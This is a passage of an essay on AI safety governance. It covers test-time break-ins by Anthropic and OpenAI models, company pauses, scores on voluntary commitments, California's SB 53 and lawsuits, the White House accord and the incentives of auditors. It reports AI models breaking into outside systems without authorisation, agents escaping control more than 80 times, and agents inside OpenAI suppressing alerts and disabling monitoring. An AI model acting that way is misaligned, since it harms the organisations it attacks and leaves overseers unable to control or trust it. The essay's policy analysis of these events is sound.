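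Anthropic's models rarely broke into real computer systems during testing, but the break-ins were serious. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Each incident happened after an outside test environment mistakenly gave the models an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

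Anthropic then paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside testers for several weeks, and its own for a shorter time. It also paused some of the riskier training environments, and a few were still closed at the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The halt to outside tests removed the immediate danger that a test would damage someone's systems, but independent testers could learn less about the models while it lasted.

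Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. This is a problem for any commitment to pause when tests show that a model is dangerous, because if the tests miss the danger, the company can release the model without breaking its commitment.

The public also learned about Anthropic's pauses late. On 14 August the company said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped their usual roles. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. Anyone comparing the companies in mid-August could see only what each had chosen to announce.

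### Who made the decisions

Managers announced the developers' decisions in 2026, and there is little public evidence that anyone above them compelled those decisions. OpenAI did not mention its Safety and Security Committee when it announced the August pause or when it declared Astra ready for release. The committee had obtained two earlier delays and may have pressed for these decisions in private. Anthropic's trust may also have had some private influence.

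Employees probably had more influence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. In 2023 employees brought back a chief executive by threatening to leave, and the same threat may now push managers towards caution. It can do so only while the employees a company can't replace care about safety and believe that another employer would do better.

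Freedman also said that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's behaviour from inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at the time. Investors could have seen a pause as a sign of lost revenue, but a second attack during a share sale might have frightened them more. It is therefore hard to tell whether the companies paused despite the profit motive or partly because of it.

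The US government provided the clearest case of an outsider stopping a release. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, the public successor to Mythos, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security and relied on export-control law, so it didn't need to show that Anthropic had broken any promise.

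### Scoring the promises

Individual cases can mislead because the best-known ones are often the most dramatic. Two projects have scored many companies against the same criteria. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and publishing reports on their safety.

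The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. A company earned a point for each criterion that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple last with 4. The average score was 53 per cent.

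The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The 37 indicators were broader than the White House promises and included the companies' safety frameworks, harm to users and whistleblower protection. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but no company did better than a D+ on its plans for preventing catastrophe. Companies also received only Ds and Fs for this in the previous edition, which the reviewers found "jarring", according to Fortune (2025).

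| Developer | Form of control | White House promises, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, mid-2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google | Ordinary, founders' extra votes | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | Ordinary | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Ordinary | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | Ordinary, founder control | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) |
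| Inflection | PBC | 36.7% | Not graded |
| xAI | Ordinary since 2024, founder control | Not a signatory | 0.65 (F) |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places on both lists, which looks like good evidence for nonprofit control and public benefit corporations. On the White House promises they averaged 81.7 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. If corporate structure made no difference and every order were equally likely, these two would still take the top two of the six places about one time in 15.

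### Whether structure explains the scores

The result changes if the comparison includes Inflection, a smaller developer that was also a public benefit corporation. The three companies with unusual structures then average 66.7 per cent, slightly below the average for the four with ordinary structures. Inflection is not a fair test, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024 and few people remained to publish safety documents. Even so, the conclusion is weak, because including one small company reverses it.

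Membership in an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, predicts the scores better. The six large developers in the table all belonged to it and averaged 74.4 per cent, while the ten companies outside it averaged 40.7 per cent. The Forum may have helped its members, since it published guidance on carrying out such commitments. Its members also tend to be rich companies at the front of the field, with staff to write reports and many people watching them.

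Both scoring systems reward disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave no point for a promise that a company kept without publishing evidence, and they gave credit for useful steps even when the company also did things that undermined them. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft, but some of them may have had good security and kept the details secret to avoid helping thieves, while others may have had poor security. The Future of Life Institute likewise had to assume that companies' official reports were true. It also stopped collecting evidence before the July break-ins, so its grades for OpenAI and Anthropic reflect what the companies had published about their safeguards more than how those safeguards performed.

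The White House study scored whether companies give their trust and safety teams enough resources or the authority to act, which is particularly relevant to who can enforce a commitment. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest total scores. OpenAI and Anthropic may only have published too little about their teams' powers, but the result shows how much the ranking depends on which criteria go into the total.

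The AI Safety Index is also a problematic source of evidence about the effects of corporate structure, because its governance grade takes structure into account. Anthropic's B in that category is partly a reward for its structure. Averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0. The order stays the same, but OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, scores only about 0.1 higher than Google DeepMind. Google is far ahead of Meta, although neither has a mission guardian.

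Founders also choose their companies' structures, and those who worry about dangerous AI are more likely to set up a trust or a nonprofit, hire safety researchers and publish their findings. Anthropic might have earned nearly the same grades if its founders had set up an ordinary company and kept control of it. A structure could still matter later, when the founders have left or changed their minds, but grades from a company's early years can't show whether it does.

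Looking at the same company over time avoids part of this problem. Anthropic was still a public benefit corporation with a trust when it dropped its promise to pause, so that structure wasn't enough to preserve the promise. OpenAI kept its C+ in the first edition of the index after its restructuring and fell to a C in the second, which gives critics of the restructuring some support. But a drop of one step is weak evidence, because Google DeepMind kept the same C without changing its structure, and the experts who grade companies may be stricter in one edition than in another.

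The break-ins allow a fairer comparison, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused part of their work for a few weeks, tightened their security and carried on. But both have unusual corporate structures, so their similar responses don't show what an ordinary company would have done.

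## Laws and outside auditors

A government can enforce a safety commitment without owning stock, even if nobody has lost money. If a developer skips a promised test and its shares rise, shareholders have nothing to sue over, but an attorney general can still penalise the company.

A law can also bind competitors. If every large developer has to spend an extra month on tests, all of them release later and none gains on the others, though any rival outside the law's reach would gain on them.

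### How a voluntary framework becomes a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law written specifically for developers of the most advanced AI models. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

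Suppose a large developer promises on its website that an outside laboratory will test each new top model for biological-weapons risk before release. Without SB 53, the company could skip the test and suffer only embarrassment. The law changes this in four steps:

1. The developer must write and publish a frontier safety framework that explains how it assesses dangers and what safeguards it applies. Suppose it puts the laboratory test in this document.
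2. It must follow the framework. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Skipping the test is now illegal.
3. Before releasing the model, it must publish a report that includes the results of its safety assessments. If it claims that the laboratory ran the test, it commits another violation by making a false statement.
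4. The attorney general can sue for the penalties. Members of the public can't sue over these breaches.

Shareholders can't sue under SB 53 either, but the law gives them stronger oversight claims against directors than a voluntary commitment would. A board that never asks whether the company follows its framework is now ignoring a legal duty, and directors who approve the release without the test are knowingly making the company break the law. Shareholders may still have little reason to sue, since a $1 million penalty costs a company with 1 billion shares only a tenth of a cent per share.

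### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

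OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it both posed a high cybersecurity risk and could work on its own for long periods. The accusation remains unproven, but the dispute shows that a framework can be as incomplete as a contract, and that a developer benefits from its own unclear drafting. Lawmakers also exempted false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

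California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). If a court agrees, a developer could face penalties for a misleading safety claim even if that claim appears nowhere in its framework.

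IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 cases counted as one violation, the OpenAI Foundation and the company would each owe up to $200,000. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, each defendant would owe up to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the alleged misconduct, which would deter the company more than a small fixed fine.

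### What different laws demand

Several other governments have passed laws for the largest developers, and they differ most in who checks the company's work.

| Law | What a large developer owes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | A state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
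| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | An outside auditor |
| The EU's AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, which can examine a model itself |

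By October 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into an emergency off switch for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The maximum fines look very different beside a developer's income. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion works out at about $128,000 a minute.

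| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of annual worldwide revenue | About $2 billion at the third-quarter rate | 11 days |

(The EU calculates its fine from the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company would pay less than this.)

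A fine deters a profitable breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. If a developer earns $200 million by skipping a test and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be more than $400 million. The EU's maximum fine is large enough, but the American maximums are far too small. The American fines may still have some effect, because a company that plans to sell software to banks and governments doesn't want a court to find that it broke a safety law.

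The EU can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. SB 53 gives California no such power over AI models, although the state has it over driverless cars. In November 2026, after a series of traffic violations, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo to take its cars off freeways immediately. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) adds that Waymo then voluntarily took its cars off highways in its other markets too. AI is harder to police because outsiders can't watch a model in training the way drivers could film Waymo's cars.

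### What developers still decide

SB 53 mostly holds developers to the commitments they chose to write down. A company that promises an outside test before every release is legally required to run it, while a competitor that promises only to "consider" outside testing can release without a test as long as it considered one. Both companies are subject to the same law, but only the first can be punished for skipping a test, which gives both a reason to promise less.

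A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't require the state's approval. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law would have penalised Anthropic for breaking that promise while it was in the framework, but not for removing it.

Dangerous events can also fall outside the reporting rules. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of reportable incident during drafting to include only incidents that cause harm. If a developer lost control of a model and it broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the developer wouldn't clearly have to report it.

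According to the same analysis, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made developers' assessments of internally used models confidential. Developers still send summaries of these assessments to the state, but the public can't read them. The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to the California State Assembly.

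Fortune reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company hadn't opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards. During its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on critics, including the Midas Project and Encode, a group that helped draft SB 53. Encode's lawyer called this intimidation, while Kwon said OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk or to competitors (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*).

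In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover much of what went wrong in the attack. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for competitors to catch up, though a rule that benefits OpenAI may still be a good one.

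State governments have few people to enforce these laws. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, California's attorney general was planning to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires would have to question companies that employ many of the world's leading AI researchers.

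California also has a financial stake in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a multibillion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. This stake didn't stop California from suing OpenAI, but a law that drove these companies away would be expensive for the state.

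Federal politicians may weaken state laws too. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and California's attorney general has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, but if Congress overrode the law without replacing it, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again.

Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since each state could impose a different test. States can also act against one developer and not its rivals. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI's competitors could continue without the same oversight. A federal law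 could avoid this problem, but only if it imposed requirements on developers.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to:

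- monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results and make sure that problems are fixed

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord is not legally enforceable. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide with that auditor what to examine. The signatories agreed to develop shared standards and accepted that turning the accord's steps into law might make sense.

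The fourth promise changed little for some companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder's votes decide who sits on the board, so a safety committee may be independent of the managers but still depend on the founder.

Earlier in September, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator, unlike an auditor who reads the records once a year, can watch a test as it happens and ask the engineers why they stopped it early. OpenAI named four organisations for this work in November. On 4 October, the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

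Embedded evaluators have no authority to stop a release, but they have information that an attorney general, who does have authority, mostly lacks. A law could make both more useful, for example by requiring evaluators to report serious problems to the state and forbidding the company to dismiss them for doing so. Developers might then share less with evaluators, but giving evaluators a legal right of access could limit that.

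### Who pays the auditor

Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If it rejects the developer's safeguards and loses the client, it gives up $50 million. If it approves inadequate safeguards and a disaster exposes the mistake, it loses $500 million of other business. But if the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from approving them is $500,000, so a firm that cared only about money would approve them.

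Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain business from stricter requirements, but her concern is legitimate because the accord lets companies choose who checks them.

Changing who hires and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution from industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

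A state could assign AI auditors in a similar way. This would work best for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a developer ran a test before release. It would work less well for judging whether safeguards are adequate, because a second auditor could honestly disagree with the first. There may also be too few qualified firms to assign at random, and many of their experts will have worked for the developers or will hope to.

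### Whether internal structure still matters

California's investigation shows how much a regulator depends on the company it is investigating. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about its security incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. The state learned of the 80 losses of control from OpenAI and has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

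Employees can fill some of this gap. SB 53 requires developers to set up an internal channel for safety concerns and forbids them to retaliate against the employees it covers. Those employees can sue over retaliation, which is the only part of the law that private individuals can enforce. The law doesn't protect contractors, even though a contractor running a safety test may be the first to see a bad result.

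Sometimes even a company's employees won't know about a safety problem. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A reporting duty can't make a company disclose a problem it hasn't detected, so someone inside has to be willing to pay for better monitoring before a regulator can learn of it.

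Under a law like SB 53, a developer's owners and managers decide what its safety framework promises, which auditor to hire and whether a strange event is serious enough to report. An owner who cares only about profit can choose the least expensive option the law allows each time. The operator of the New Jersey detention centre did this when it hired former warehouse guards to meet its staffing terms.

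A mission guardian could improve those choices if it had a formal role in them. If Anthropic had needed its trustees' consent to change its framework, rather than only having to consult them, the trustees could have kept the promise to pause in the framework, and SB 53 would have made breaking that promise illegal. The trustees wouldn't have needed to dismiss a chief executive or win over the staff to enforce it, because the attorney general could have gone to court. But the penalty would still have been at most $1 million per violation, and a judge would have had to decide what "adequate" safeguards were.
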